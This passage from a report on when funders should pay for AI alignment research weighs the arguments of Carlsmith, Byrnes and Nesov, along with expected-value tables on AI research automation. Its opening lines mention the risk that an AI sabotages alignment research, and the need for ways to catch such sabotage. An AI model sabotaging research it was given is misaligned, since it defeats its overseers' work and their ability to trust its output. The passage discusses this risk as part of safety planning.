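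The plan could fail because the AI sabotages the research, people can't tell good work from bad, or there is too little time to use the AI even if it works. Carlsmith therefore still considers the ability to slow AI development extremely important.

His argument gives a funder some reason to postpone research that AI will soon do well, such as trying many variations of a training method, but a stronger reason to start work that automation depends on. People need reliable tests, ways of catching sabotage and examples of good research before they can safely hand the work over to AI. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people chose the faults and benchmarks, and training against only one benchmark produced gains that didn't carry over. Paying for better benchmarks now would make later AI labour more useful.

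### Why some work cannot wait until the end

A funder could also leave most alignment research until developers have systems close to the dangerous ones. Byrnes, in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, accepts that some work, such as checking the final code for errors, has to wait for this stage, and that researchers will know more by then. But he objects to postponing current work for these reasons, because researchers will have very little time at that stage.

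Much of his case rests on serial research and other work that extra people can't speed up. New concepts need time to develop, experts need time to accept them, and researchers have to build and test complicated tools. Late in the process, even a correct finding might be useless if it showed that the whole approach was wrong, since there would be no time to start again. An early hint could influence which kind of AI developers build.

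Byrnes also rejects hastening powerful AI to begin this final research sooner, because doing so has the same effect as putting all alignment researchers to sleep for several years and waking them when the systems are ready. They could instead do useful work during those years and still do the final research afterwards.

AI labour weakens part of Byrnes's argument. He was mainly comparing researchers now with researchers later, and AI systems can work day and night and don't need years of training. They might also shorten serial research, if they can take each step faster. They are less likely to speed up agreement between companies, government decisions, or experiments that must run for months. A funder who accepts Byrnes's argument should therefore start early on research whose results people will need time to understand and adopt, even if AI could produce those results quickly.

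### What unfinished research is worth

This report has so far assumed that research that misses the deadline is worth nothing. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that AI systems could continue work that people had no hope of finishing. Even a very incomplete theory would let people direct an AI towards a promising question instead of relying on the AI's own judgement. He thinks this applies especially to theories of agents and decision-making, which might otherwise take decades to become useful.

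In the earlier example, AI works six times as fast as people, so each year of human work saves it two months. That saving hardly matters if AI labour is certain to arrive a year before the deadline, but it does matter if a year is only the average, because the actual gap could be shorter.

| Human work already done | Time AI needs to finish | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 61% |
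| 1 year | 4 months | 72% |
| 2 years | 2 months | 85% |

With a prize of 30, the first year's work adds 3.3 to the expected value, about what the year costs. With a prize of 300, it adds ten times its cost. These figures assume that the AI can do the research and that the human work is on the right track.

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that someone must also choose to pursue the research. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect a research direction, they may never assign AI systems to it, and the early work will probably be wasted. He concluded that researchers should make their work credible to those leaders, prepare to supervise AI researchers, and postpone projects that are mostly engineering until engineering is cheap.

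John Wentworth, another researcher, disagreed about who will decide, because he expected at least one company to keep selling access to models close to the best available, which outsiders could use on their own ideas. Other commenters doubted this, since companies might keep their strongest models private for fear of misuse, or need most of their computing power for their own research. An outside funder can reduce the risk by agreeing with a company in advance on access to its models, or by documenting the work well enough for another team to continue it.

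Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, estimated that short timelines still make long-term research about a tenth as useful. He also worried that early work on the wrong theory could lead AI systems to repeat its mistakes. For illustration, suppose that an unfinished direction keeps a tenth of its value. The direction costs 10, would be worth 100 if finished, and takes 4.6 years, as learning from human feedback did. If the median date for transformative AI is the end of 2027, it has a 6 percent chance of finishing:

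- The chance of finishing is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6, which is less than the cost.
- The unfinished work is worth 0.94 × 10 = 9.4 if someone continues it.

Together these exceed the cost if there is more than a 43 percent chance that someone continues the work. Most of the value of slow research under short timelines may therefore come from what happens to it after people stop working on it. A funder who relies on this should ask who would take over the work and what they would need.

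Chen and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence against Nesov's claim, at least for research with clear scores. They gave 30 groups of agents a human researcher's idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well. A head start is probably worth more where agents choose poor directions, as they did in Kirgis and colleagues' study. However, nobody has shown that agents can turn an unfinished theory into a working method.

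### If capabilities research speeds up first

AI may speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, before it speeds up alignment research. The main reason is that capabilities researchers can usually measure whether a change has worked, while alignment researchers, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, have to rely on indirect signs. Chen and colleagues also fear that alignment will improve more slowly once its remaining problems take days or weeks to observe. Companies also have more to gain commercially from capabilities research.

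If AI speeds up capabilities research first, the deadline will move closer before alignment research gets any faster. Suppose transformative AI would normally arrive in four years, but after one year AI makes capabilities research four times as fast. The remaining three years of progress then take nine months, so the deadline moves to month 21. The table shows when alignment work that would normally take three years would finish if AI later makes it four times as fast too, and can continue what people have done.

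| Alignment research speeds up in | Work started today finishes in | Work started at the speed-up finishes in |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 21 |
| Month 15 | Month 20 | Month 24 |
| Month 18 | Month 23 | Month 27 |

Even if alignment and capabilities research speed up at the same time, a funder who waits has no time to spare. If alignment research speeds up three months after capabilities research, only work that began today finishes in time. If the lag is six months, starting today and waiting are both too late, and the funder would have needed an earlier start or slower progress toward transformative AI.

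This forecast is far from certain. Some capabilities research needs very large training runs, which extra AI researchers can't easily shorten. Chen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, needed only half an hour on one processor for each attempt. Carlsmith adds that difficulty in judging results will also hold back parts of capabilities research, and that companies will work hard to solve this problem. Their progress could also help alignment researchers.

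A funder can affect the order to some extent. It can pay people to turn vague alignment problems into ones AI systems can test, and to write detailed research plans for the systems to follow. It can also ask companies to give alignment researchers early access to new models. That preparation takes time, so even a funder who expects AI to eventually do most alignment research has work to pay for now.
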